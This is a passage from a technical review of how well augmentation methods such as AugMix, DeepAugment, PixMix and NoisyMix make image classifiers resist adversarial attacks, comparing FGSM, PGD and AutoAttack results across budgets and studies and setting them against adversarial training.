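| Defence A | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Defence B | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Defence C | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Defence A shows extreme gradient masking, because it appears almost unaffected by the first attack but has no robustness. On Defence C, FAB fools the model on no additional images, while Square, which uses no gradients, is the strongest of the four attacks. Defence B's accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under any single attack because the attacks succeed on different images. The gradient-based attacks give similar results on the adversarially trained network, which suggests that its robustness is real.

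For 13 of the 49 models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 points lower than the original papers reported, and for eight it was more than 30 points lower.

AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). Other methods can prove lower bounds, but these often greatly underestimate robustness unless the network's training took the proof into account. *RobustBench*, the paper's public ranking of robust classifiers, therefore uses AutoAttack and also records any lower accuracy found by another attack. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation each time they classify an image, because standard attacks tend to fail on these even when the classifiers aren't robust. Training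 with AugMix, DeepAugment or SIN adds none of these features to a network, so AutoAttack should be fairly reliable on the resulting models.

### What a one-step attack can hide

Many augmentation papers use a much weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), papers on mixing augmentation methods use FGSM more often than any other attack. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and changes every pixel value by the full budget, which amounts to PGD with one step of size ε and no random start. If the loss curves between the original image and the edge of the budget, that single step can miss adversarial examples that PGD would find.

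The original paper on one of these methods, *mixup* (2017), shows that a single-step attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Mixup blends pairs of training images and, unlike AugMix, also blends their labels. On ImageNet, under the single-step FGSM attack with a budget of 4/255, a standard ResNet-101 kept 9.3% accuracy and the mixup model kept 24.8%, which the paper describes as 2.7 times more robust. When the attack took ten steps with the same budget, accuracy fell to 0.1% for the standard model and 0.4% for the mixup model. The mixup model's top-five accuracy under this attack was slightly lower than the standard model's (4.2% against 6.6%).

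*Manifold Mixup* (2018), which blends the network's internal activations, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Ordinary mixup raised accuracy under FGSM from 36.32% to 71.51%, and Manifold Mixup raised it further, but Manifold Mixup did not significantly improve accuracy under PGD. The paper warns that gradient masking can produce such results.

Uddin, Monira and colleagues (2020) tested *SaliencyMix* only against FGSM. Their method cuts an eye-catching patch from one training image, pastes it into another and mixes the labels in proportion. On ImageNet under this attack, a standard ResNet-50 had 8.2% accuracy, a mixup model 24.4%, CutMix (which chooses the patch at random) 31.0% and SaliencyMix 32.96%. They give no attack budget, so the numbers are hard to compare with others. The mixup result is close to the 24.8% in the original mixup paper, where a ten-step attack removed nearly all of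 the apparent robustness. SaliencyMix's advantage might also disappear under a ten-step attack.

Even under FGSM, the ranking is not stable. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, *SAGE* (2022) used a budget of 8/255 and measured 46.52% for SaliencyMix, below the standard model's 49.24%. The standard model's score is suspiciously high, since *Puzzle Mix* (2020) measured 11.11% for one standard network and 36.08% for another with the same attack, budget and dataset.

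*Puzzle Mix* also tested AugMix. On CIFAR-100, AugMix reduced FGSM error from 88.89% to 76.99% for an 18-layer ResNet and from 63.92% to 55.59% for a Wide ResNet. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, the error fell only from 91.85% to 90.00% at the smaller budget of 4/255. The CIFAR-100 results are encouraging, but the mixup results show why a gain under FGSM should be confirmed with a stronger attack.

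*DiffuseMix* (Islam, Zaheer and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to restyle part of each training image, then blends in a fractal pattern. It reports FGSM error rates that are far too low, including 17.38% on CIFAR-100. Comparing its table with the one in *Puzzle Mix* for the same type of network suggests why.

| Training | Clean error in *Puzzle Mix* | FGSM error in *Puzzle Mix* | "FGSM error" in *DiffuseMix* |
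|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.67% | 88.89% | 23.67% |
| Mixup | 23.16% | 70.09% | 23.16% |
| Manifold Mixup | 20.98% | 73.09% | 20.98% |
| CutMix | 23.20% | 86.38% | 23.20% |
| AugMix | 24.69% | 76.99% | 43.33% |
| Puzzle Mix | 19.62% | 79.47% | 19.62% |

Apart from the AugMix row, the "FGSM errors" for these earlier methods are the clean errors from *Puzzle Mix*. The AugMix figure of 43.33% matches CutMix's clean error on Tiny ImageNet, so it is probably a copying mistake. DiffuseMix's reported FGSM error of 17.38% is slightly lower than its clean error of 17.50%, and on Tiny ImageNet the two differ by only 0.3 points. The table almost certainly shows errors without any attack, so it provides no evidence about adversarial robustness.

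Weak tests remain common. *ContextMix* (2024) also used FGSM for its adversarial test on ImageNet. *Region Mixup* (2024) added the Square attack but allowed it only 100 queries, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, the paper's method kept 25.02% accuracy under this attack and CutMix kept 17.03%, but under FGSM CutMix was ahead, with 2.69% against 2.20%. If an image counted as robust only when both attacks failed, every model in the comparison would score below 3%.

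FGSM also overstates the robustness of models that are truly robust, though by less. Liu and colleagues measured an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy at 44.5% under FGSM, 38.7% under 100-step PGD and 34.1% under AutoAttack.

### Comparing budgets across norms and image sizes

Two studies may both use strong attacks and still disagree because their budgets differ in ways that the numbers hide. An L-infinity budget of r lets each of an image's n pixel values change by at most r, so the L2 length of the whole change satisfies

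$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{n\,r^2}=r\sqrt{n}.$$

The set of changes within an L-infinity budget of r (the L-infinity ball) therefore fits inside the L2 ball of radius r√n, with its corners on that ball's surface. The table gives this radius for r = 1/255 at three image sizes. The last column gives the change per pixel value when an attacker spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly across all pixel values.

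| Image size | Pixel values | L2 radius containing L-infinity 1/255 | L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 0.22 | 2.3/255 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 0.87 | 0.58/255 |
| 224 × 224 (usual for ImageNet) | 150,528 | 1.52 | 0.33/255 |

An L2 budget of 0.5 covers every L-infinity change up to 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10, but only up to a third of 1/255 on a full-size ImageNet photograph. A model that withstands an L2 budget of 0.5 on ImageNet has therefore passed a much easier test, in L-infinity terms, than one that withstands it on CIFAR-10. A model that withstands every L-infinity change up to 1/255 on ImageNet may still fail under an L2 budget of 1.52, which covers all of those changes but also lets the attacker alter a few pixels much more.

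The linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues shows why image size can matter for L-infinity attacks too. An L-infinity budget of ε can shift its score by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. An L2 budget of ε can shift it by up to ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 length of the weight vector. When all n weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is √n times ‖w‖₂. So if two such classifiers are equally sensitive to L2 changes, the one for ImageNet images is seven times as sensitive to L-infinity changes as the one for CIFAR-10. Real networks are not linear and their weights are not equal, so seven is only a rough guide, but it is one reason to expect 2/255 to be harder to withstand on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Having 1,000 classes instead of ten probably makes it harder still, because an attacker has many more wrong labels to reach.

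RobustBench uses perturbation budgets of L-infinity 8/255 and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and L-infinity 4/255 for ImageNet. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that 8/255 is unrealistically large. They trained a simple detector on the spatial frequencies of attacked CIFAR-10 images. It missed none of the AutoAttack images but 53% of those from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change. They also found that AutoAttack generally became easier to detect as image size increased, and concluded that results on small images may not carry over to larger ones.

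This is a reasonable objection to treating a RobustBench score as a measure of practical security. It matters less for comparing classifiers, because a detector protects the system around a classifier without making the classifier more accurate. The attacks in these experiments also did not try to evade the detector, though a real attacker might. At the large budget used, AutoAttack fooled the standard CIFAR-10 network on every image. This is another drawback of large budgets, because if every model without adversarial training scores zero, the results cannot show whether augmentation helped.

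### Robustness curves

A robustness curve avoids this problem by plotting robust accuracy against the budget. Liu and colleagues computed such curves for 55 ImageNet models in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. For each image, they used a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. If r(xᵢ) is that smallest budget for image xᵢ, and zero for an image that the model already gets wrong, the curve for N images is

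$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : r(x_i)>\varepsilon\,\},$$

where # means "the number of". The curve starts at the clean accuracy and can only fall as the budget grows. The area under it equals the average smallest budget.

Suppose two models both have a clean accuracy of 75%. For every image the models classify correctly, the attack needs a budget of 0.6/255 to fool the first model and 1.2/255 to fool the second. At 0.5/255, both models score 75%. At 1/255, the first scores 0% and the second still scores 75%. At 2/255, both score 0%. The second model is twice as robust, but a study at 0.5/255 or 2/255 would find no difference. Accuracy falls more gradually in real models, but the measured benefit of augmentation can still depend on whether a study uses a small or a large budget.

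Which of two models is more robust can also change with the budget. Liu and colleagues compared two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-152, one trained at 4/255 and the other at 16/255 with feature denoising. At 4/255, the first was more accurate under AutoAttack (46.7% against 41.0%), but at 8/255 the second was more accurate. Among models without adversarial training, several with high clean accuracy, including a Swin Transformer, lost accuracy especially fast as the budget grew. Two earlier studies disagreed over whether Transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the studies' different budgets.

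### Scores of defended models

Adversarially trained models show what scores a real defence can reach. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs using models from their software toolkit, *EasyRobust*. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 34.9% under attack and 65.1% on clean images. Their best model, a Swin-B Transformer, scored 47.42% under attack and 75.05% on clean images, and their weakest, an older convolutional network, VGG13, scored 23.08% under attack. The sampling error with 5,000 images is about 0.7 points, so the ResNet-50 result is consistent with the 34.1% that Liu and colleagues measured on 1,000 images.

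The Swin-B results differ much more, since Liu and colleagues reached 57.3% with the same type of network. Their larger Swin-L scored 62.3%, the highest result in their 2023 comparison. Differences in training, including augmentation, probably explain much of the gap between the Swin-B results. When Liu and colleagues added RandAugment, a random selection of ordinary image edits, to the adversarial training of a smaller Swin network, its AutoAttack score rose from 48.7% to 49.7%. Adding mixup raised it to 54.9%. They attribute these gains to reduced overfitting, a serious problem in adversarial training. Augmentation can thus improve robustness considerably when combined with adversarial training, but these results do not show that it helps on its own.

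The best CIFAR-10 model in a 2021 snapshot of RobustBench scored 66.58% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and an additional attack lowered this only to 66.56%.

*EasyRobust* also includes AugMix, DeepAugment and SIN, but Mao and colleagues tested those models only on corruptions, renditions and similar changes, not under AutoAttack. The relevant comparison is therefore the roughly 35% that adversarial training achieves at 4/255 on a ResNet-50, the network that most augmentation studies use. The same defended network should do at least as well at 2/255, because every change within the smaller budget is also within the larger one.

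## Models retrained under one protocol and then attacked

Robust accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because the networks, training and attacks differ. Calian and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training every model themselves with the same code and general settings, then attacking them all in the same way. Their comparison, designed to test a new method called AdversarialAugment, also includes a standard model, AugMix, DeepAugment, and AugMix combined with DeepAugment, but not Stylized-ImageNet.

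All the models are ResNet-50s, and the CIFAR-10 models trained for 300 epochs. Calian and colleagues attacked them with AutoAttack and with MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that targets each wrong class in turn. Together, the two attacks should have missed few adversarial examples.

### Results on CIFAR-10

| Training | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C error | L-infinity 1/255 | L-infinity 2/255 | L2 0.5 |
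|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.17% | 29.37% | 17.37% | 0.47% | 0.00% |
| AugMix | 96.09% | 12.26% | 42.26% | 7.17% | 0.13% |
| DeepAugment | 92.60% | 11.94% | 60.16% | 23.55% | 3.46% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 95.42% | 7.99% | 62.78% | 23.21% | 2.87% |
| SAM | 96.17% | 24.59% | 48.10% | 6.86% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 8/255 | 86.08% | 23.64% | 82.32% | 78.20% | 51.66% |
| Adversarial, L2 0.5 | 91.02% | 17.42% | 85.98% | 79.77% | 67.06% |

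The last three columns give accuracy under attack. (SAM is an optimisation method without corruption-robust augmentation, explained below.)

At the smallest budget, 1/255, AugMix raises accuracy by 25 points and DeepAugment by 43. Differences in clean accuracy account for little of the gain, since the attack left 19% of the standard model's correct answers intact, compared with 44% for AugMix and 65% for DeepAugment. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about half a point, but Calian and colleagues report one figure per method and do not show how much results vary between training runs.

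The gains shrink quickly as the attack budget grows. AugMix's accuracy is 7.17% at 2/255 and almost zero at an L2 budget of 0.5, which on CIFAR-10 includes every L-infinity change up to 2.3/255. DeepAugment's accuracy falls more slowly but is still far below that of the adversarially trained models, which keep nearly 80% accuracy at 2/255.

AugMix and DeepAugment have almost the same corruption error, so that error is a poor guide to their accuracy under attack. DeepAugment does better only on noise, where its error is 12.88% against 21.11% for AugMix, while AugMix does slightly better on blur, weather and digital distortions. This pattern would fit Ford and colleagues' prediction that resistance to noise and resistance to attack rise together.

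Adding AugMix to DeepAugment reduces the corruption error by another third but seems to add no robustness to attack. Accuracy under attack rises by 2.6 points at a budget of 1/255, about as much as clean accuracy does, and falls slightly at the two larger budgets.

### A weak standard model

SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, suggests that part of AugMix's gain has little to do with corruptions. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose loss also stays low when they change slightly, which researchers call a flat minimum. With θ for the weights, Δ for a change to them and ρ for the largest change allowed, it minimises

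$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(h_{\theta+\Delta}(x),\,y)\big].$$

At each training step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. It doesn't change the training images beyond the usual crops and flips.

In the comparison by Calian and colleagues, SAM beats AugMix at 1/255 (48.10% against 42.26%) and roughly equals it at 2/255, but its corruption error is twice AugMix's. On Gaussian noise, SAM makes more errors than the standard model (58.5% against 49.8%), so a model can become more robust to small attacks while becoming less robust to noise. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of Ford and colleagues' prediction. SAM had an advantage in the comparison, because Calian and colleagues trained five versions with different settings and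 reported the one with the best robust accuracy on the training data.

The standard model's low clean accuracy is another reason for caution. Calian and colleagues list another team's standard ResNet-50 at 94.80% clean accuracy, 3.6 points higher than their own. AugMix and SAM both exceed 96%, but some of their apparent benefit may come from fixing a training recipe that did not suit the standard model.

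The choice of optimiser can change robust accuracy substantially while barely affecting clean accuracy. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at 1/255, averaging the results over three runs. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for such networks, accuracy was 37.9% under attack and 94.5% on clean images. With Adam, it was 17.4% under attack and 93.9% on clean images. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) reached between 46.2% and 56.4% under attack, depending on ρ, the size of the weight perturbation it uses in training.

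Calian and colleagues also used a form of SGD, but their standard model's 17.37% is close to the Adam result. Their stronger attack explains some of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced PGD with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 32/255, the SGD model's accuracy fell from 41.5% to 31.7%. A similar drop from 37.9% would still leave that model about ten points above Calian and colleagues' model.

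The SAM results agree much better. In an earlier version of the same work, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a SAM model kept 48.9% accuracy at 1/255 and 10.2% at 2/255, compared with 48.10% and 6.86% for Calian and colleagues. This suggests that their standard model was unusually fragile, and that the 25-point difference overstates the benefit of AugMix.

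Better general training probably contributed little to DeepAugment's gain, because its clean accuracy is only 1.4 points above the standard model's. At 2/255 it also keeps more than twice as many correct answers as either SAM model. However, it is a much weaker defence than adversarial training. The 2023 SAM paper reports that adversarial training with a budget of only 1/255 kept 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 75.5% at 2/255. DeepAugment scored 92.60% and 23.55%. Adversarial training does require far more computation.

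### PixMix and a stronger baseline

*PIXMIX* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) provides a fairer comparison for AugMix, because its standard model is nearly as accurate on clean images as the augmented ones. The paper's method, PixMix, blends training photographs with intricate pictures. These are fractals downloaded from curated online collections and feature visualisations, which are images computed to activate particular neurons in a network as strongly as possible.

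PixMix starts with the original photograph or, half the time, with a version altered by an ordinary edit such as rotation. It then blends in up to four more images by adding or multiplying pixel values. Each added image is an edited copy of the same photograph or a picture from the collection. The label stays the same.

They trained Wide ResNets and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

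| Training | Clean error, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C error | Attack error, CIFAR-10 | Attack error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.4% | 26.4% | 91.3% | 96.8% |
| Cutout | 3.6% | 25.9% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| Mixup | 4.2% | 21.0% | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| CutMix | 4.0% | 26.5% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| AutoAugment | 3.9% | 22.2% | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| AugMix | 4.3% | 12.4% | 86.8% | 95.6% |
| PixMix | 4.2% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 92.9% |

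On CIFAR-10, AugMix raises accuracy under attack from 8.7% to 13.2%, and PixMix raises it to 17.9%. Clean errors are almost equal, so a poorly trained baseline cannot explain these gains. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues trained AugMix without its consistency loss to save memory, so the full method might have done better. But AutoAttack would probably have lowered every score. Under the stronger attack used by Calian and colleagues, the standard model's accuracy was only 0.47% at the same budget, though that model was also weaker.

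The other methods show that improving clean accuracy or corruption error is not enough to lower error under attack. Cutout has the lowest clean error in the table and the highest error under attack. Mixup and AutoAugment each reduce corruption error by at least four points but do worse than the standard model under attack.

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues also varied what PixMix blends into the photograph. Their CIFAR-100 results show an even clearer difference between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness.

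| Images blended in | CIFAR-100-C error | Attack error |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Edited copies of the photograph only | 34.1% | 96.7% |
| With black-and-white fractals from an earlier dataset | 33.9% | 98.2% |
| With the new colour fractals | 32.3% | 95.5% |
| With feature visualisations | 30.3% | 91.5% |
| With colour fractals and feature visualisations | 30.5% | 92.9% |

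Blending a photograph with edited copies of itself, which is similar to AugMix, cuts the corruption error by almost a third but barely changes the attack error. Adding black-and-white fractals increases the attack error. Most of PixMix's gain under attack depends on the feature visualisations. This may be because they are computed much like adversarial examples, by changing an image to raise a value computed by a network. Recomputing them for the network in training lowered the attack error further, to 90.6%, but slowed training substantially.

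These improvements are still small, and they start from very low accuracy. On CIFAR-100, PixMix classifies 7.1% of images correctly under attack, compared with 3.2% for the standard model.

### Flat minima as an explanation

If SAM can produce gains as large as AugMix's, the two may work in the same way. Zhang and colleagues argue informally that SAM should help against attacks on images. A network layer that multiplies its input x by weights W outputs Wx. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to that output, and changing the weights by Δ adds Δx. Later layers receive a small disturbance in both cases, so a network that has learnt to tolerate one may also tolerate the other.

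They also analyse a simple problem with two classes, +1 and −1. One input equals the label with probability p, and the attacker's changes are too small to flip its sign. The other n inputs are random, with a variance of 1 and an average of η times the label, where η is small. Together they are informative, but an attacker can easily disturb them. A linear classifier is more robust when it gives more weight to the first input relative to the sum of the others. After standard training, that ratio is

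$$W^*=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}.$$

Adversarial training with budget ε replaces η with η − ε, because the attacker can cancel ε of the signal in every weak input. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the ratio doubles. SAM multiplies the ratio by approximately 1 + ⅔ρ², so allowing weight changes of up to ρ = 0.3 raises it by only 6%. Both methods shift the classifier towards the robust input, but SAM has a much smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these formulas do not carry over directly to deep networks. Under AutoAttack, SAM added 11.9 points on their 18-layer ResNet but only 2.4 on a Wide ResNet.

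Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* that if a network has a low loss on all images close to the original, its loss should also stay low when its weights change slightly, and that the reverse should hold too. Augmentation that covers the region around each original image should therefore lead to flatter minima and greater robustness.

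The proof treats the network as linear for small changes. Its guarantee is much stronger from weight changes to image changes than in reverse. With the paper's CIFAR-100 measurements, a low loss for all weight changes up to length 3 guarantees a low loss for image changes up to about length 1. Augmentation relies on the reverse direction, where the loss must stay low for image changes up to about length 263 to guarantee a low loss for weight changes up to length 1.

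AugMix and PixMix led to flatter minima than standard training. One measure averages the loss over random changes to the weights, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 1.01 for the standard model to 0.52 for AugMix and 0.37 for PixMix. Accuracy under a PGD attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 rose in the same order, from 22.3% to 29.3% and 34.8%. On CIFAR-100, both methods also improved on the standard model with all four types of network tested.

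These accuracies are too high, because the attack took 20 steps of length 0.0125 and so could move at most 0.25 from the original image, half the stated budget. The standard model was again weak, with 90.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 against more than 95% for AugMix and PixMix. The experiment therefore supports the ranking in the PixMix paper but is weak evidence for the size of the gains.

The results also give mixed support to the theory that robustness depends mostly on covering the area close to the original images. Yoo and Yoon measured how far augmented CIFAR-100 images lie from their originals. About 9.9% of AugMix images were within an L2 distance of 0.5, compared with 0.12% for PixMix and 0.01% for DeepAugment. Under the theory, AugMix should be the most robust, but PixMix was more robust in both studies, and DeepAugment was more robust in the comparison by Calian and colleagues.

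In Yoo and Yoon's CIFAR-10 test, DeepAugment did worse under attack than standard training, with 8.9% accuracy. But their DeepAugment model had a clean accuracy of only 80.92% and a corruption error of 31.92%, slightly worse than the standard model's. Calian and colleagues' DeepAugment model had a clean accuracy of 92.60% and a corruption error of 11.94%. The two teams evidently trained on very different images, though both called the method DeepAugment. DeepAugment's source networks were not designed for 32 by 32 pixel images, and Calian and colleagues note that one of them, CAE, blurs such images severely. Only one study therefore supports the large DeepAugment gain on CIFAR-10.

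The order changed again on Tiny ImageNet, under an L2 budget of 0.25. DeepAugment raised accuracy under attack from 42.1% to 47.1%, while AugMix lowered it to 38.9% and PixMix to 36.4%, although all three had higher clean accuracy than the standard model. Yoo and Yoon also list an error of 94.15% for AugMix combined with DeepAugment on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which would be far better than either method alone. This is probably a copying mistake, because the same number appears in their CIFAR-100 results for a different attack.

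### Results on ImageNet

Calian and colleagues trained their ImageNet models for 90 epochs and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD and ten restarts. AutoAttack would have been a stronger attack, but it could hardly have changed the L-infinity results.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | ImageNet-R accuracy | L-infinity 1/255 | L-infinity 2/255 | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
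| Standard | 74.88% | 82.40 | 18.04% | 0.23% | 0.01% | 15.40% | 1.82% |
| AugMix | 74.25% | 77.12 | 19.22% | 0.23% | 0.01% | 13.18% | 1.74% |
| DeepAugment | 72.25% | 73.04 | 21.67% | 0.71% | 0.02% | 18.16% | 3.61% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 71.57% | 70.05 | 22.32% | 0.35% | 0.01% | 16.07% | 2.44% |

AugMix gains nothing at 1/255, the budget at which it had gained 25 points on CIFAR-10. DeepAugment triples the standard model's accuracy, but only to 0.71%, or about 355 correct answers instead of 115 if the test used all 50,000 validation photographs. At 2/255, every model is wrong on practically every image. The combined model is the best of the four on both corruptions and renditions, but under attack it does worse than DeepAugment alone at every budget.

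The models differ more under L2 attack. On ImageNet at a budget of 0.5, the standard model reaches 15.40% accuracy, DeepAugment 18.16% and AugMix 13.18%. Calian and colleagues write that AugMix and DeepAugment alone have L2 accuracies of "less than 4% across the board" on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That is true on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet at a budget of 1.0, but not of their own ImageNet results at 0.5. These higher figures do not show that augmentation provides L2 robustness, since the standard model scores between the two at this mild budget.

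Every model in the table is more accurate at L2 1.0 than at L-infinity 1/255. This is possible because, according to the appendix, Calian and colleagues resized the test images to 224 by 224 pixels, and at that size an L2 budget of 1.0 does not cover every L-infinity change of 1/255. At the training size of 128 by 128 pixels, it would cover them all, so the true L2 accuracy could not be higher than the true L-infinity accuracy. The L2 attack may still have missed some adversarial examples, because its strength depends on a step size that Calian and colleagues do not report.

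The other two retraining studies also found almost no robustness at 2/255. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues left their ImageNet attack results out of their tables because accuracy fell to zero for every method they tested, presumably excluding the adversarially trained networks in their appendix. These methods included AugMix, SIN and PixMix, which reduced mCE from 78.2 to 71.0, 70.9 and 65.8 respectively, and ImageNet-R error from 63.8% to 61.7%, 58.5% and 60.1%.

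Just two steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of Yoo and Yoon's ImageNet models, which were 18-layer ResNets, to between 0.1% and 0.4%. DeepAugment's corruption error was 12.7 points lower than the standard model's, but its accuracy under this attack was 0.38%, compared with 0.30% for the standard model. At an L2 budget of 0.25, accuracy was 23.8% for the standard model, 23.9% for AugMix and 24.6% for DeepAugment. It was only 12.3% for StyleAug, which, like SIN, changes the style of the training images. StyleAug also had much lower clean accuracy and a higher corruption error than the standard model, so its results are a poor guide to how SIN would perform.

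None of the retrained ImageNet models fully reproduces the original methods. In Calian and colleagues' comparison, AugMix lowered the mCE by 5.3 points and DeepAugment by 9.4, compared with 11.4 and 16.3 for the original networks. The gap is probably due partly to smaller training images and, for AugMix, to training for half as long. The original networks might therefore also do somewhat better under attack.

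## Attacks on released ImageNet models

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) attacked the original trained networks that many of the teams behind these methods had released. They collected 48 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. They prepared the test images in the same way for every network because they had found that some published scores came from inconsistent procedures.

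Gavrikov and Keuper attacked the models using PGD with 40 steps and an L-infinity budget of 0.5/255. They chose this small budget because networks without adversarial training are very easy to fool. Changes of at most half a step in pixel value would often disappear when the image is saved as a file, so the test is better suited to comparing classifiers than to judging their security.

### Accuracy at a budget of 0.5/255

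| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.15% | 41.12% | 36.16% | 18.39% | 24% |
| SIN only | 60.18% | 39.76% | 40.17% | 12.33% | 20% |
| SIN and ImageNet | 74.59% | 46.91% | 41.55% | 22.47% | 30% |
| SIN and ImageNet, then ImageNet | 76.72% | 43.55% | 38.93% | 21.23% | 28% |
| PixMix | 78.09% | 52.99% | 40.31% | 23.02% | 29% |
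| AugMix | 77.53% | 50.77% | 41.03% | 30.96% | 40% |
| DeepAugment | 76.65% | 54.40% | 42.25% | 32.51% | 42% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.80% | 59.53% | 46.79% | 40.40% | 53% |
| NoisyMix | 77.05% | 54.23% | 45.77% | 50.70% | 66% |
| Noisy images | 67.22% | 44.40% | 36.64% | 48.27% | 72% |
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 80.34% | 50.02% | 41.62% | 39.90% | 50% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 1/255 | 72.04% | 38.82% | 40.96% | 66.39% | 92% |

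The ImageNet-C column gives plain accuracy, averaged over the 15 main and four additional corruption types. The last column gives accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

AugMix raises accuracy under attack by 12.6 points, DeepAugment by 14.1 and the two combined by 22.0. The combined model's clean accuracy is slightly below the standard model's, so better clean accuracy cannot explain its gain. The gains are also unlikely to be due to chance, because the sampling error with 50,000 test images is about 0.2 points, and a second standard network from a different team scored 18.88%, half a point above the first.

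The combined model's result conflicts with the comparison by Calian and colleagues, in which the retrained combination did worse than DeepAugment alone at every budget. The original networks' longer training and larger images may have contributed to the difference, but the attacks also differed.

SIN gives much weaker results. The network trained on stylised images alone is less accurate under attack than the standard one, partly because it makes many more mistakes on clean photographs. The attack also makes it misclassify a slightly larger share of the photographs it had classified correctly. Adding ordinary photographs to the training set raises accuracy under attack to 22.47%, four points above the standard model. Further training on ImageNet alone removes about a third of that gain.

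NoisyMix has the highest accuracy under attack of any network without adversarial training. Its training blends images and the network's internal activations, adds noise to both and, like AugMix, rewards stable predictions. Its corruption accuracy is almost the same as DeepAugment's, but its accuracy under attack is 18 points higher. The second-best network without adversarial training was trained on noisy images and keeps an even larger share of its correct answers under attack, although its clean accuracy is nine points below the standard model's. Noise therefore seems to help more against small attacks than the other alterations.

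PixMix gains less than AugMix here, but the PixMix paper found the opposite on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Longer training does not seem to matter much for PixMix, since a version trained for 90 epochs scored 22.28%, 0.7 points lower than the version trained for 180.

### How large the gains are

Adversarial training gives a reference point for the size of these gains. The 48 networks include a series that Salman and colleagues released in 2020, in which the networks differ only in the perturbation budget used during training. According to *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), the L2 networks in this series were trained for 90 epochs, with three attack steps per update and a step size of two thirds of the budget.

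| L2 training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Augmented network with a similar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 75.81% | 18.88% | – |
| 0.01 | 75.67% | 30.56% | AugMix, 30.96% |
| 0.03 | 75.77% | 40.05% | DeepAugment and AugMix, 40.40% |
| 0.05 | 75.58% | 46.86% | – |
| 0.1 | 74.79% | 53.76% | NoisyMix, 50.70% |
| 0.25 | 74.14% | 61.23% | – |
| 0.5 | 73.17% | 64.30% | – |

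AugMix is about as robust as a network adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 0.01. The test attack can change a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by an L2 distance of up to 0.76, which is 76 times that budget. DeepAugment combined with AugMix is as robust as a network trained with a budget of about 0.03, and NoisyMix falls between networks trained with budgets of 0.05 and 0.1.

Adversarial training at these small budgets costs almost no clean accuracy. With a budget of 0.05, it beats the combination by more than six points under attack and loses only 0.2 points on clean photographs. It may not even need more computation than AugMix. Three attack steps and one update require about four passes through the network per photograph, or the equivalent of 360 passes through ImageNet over 90 epochs. The released AugMix network processed three versions of every photograph for 180 epochs, the equivalent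 of 540 passes. (Conventional adversarial training uses more attack steps and is much slower.)

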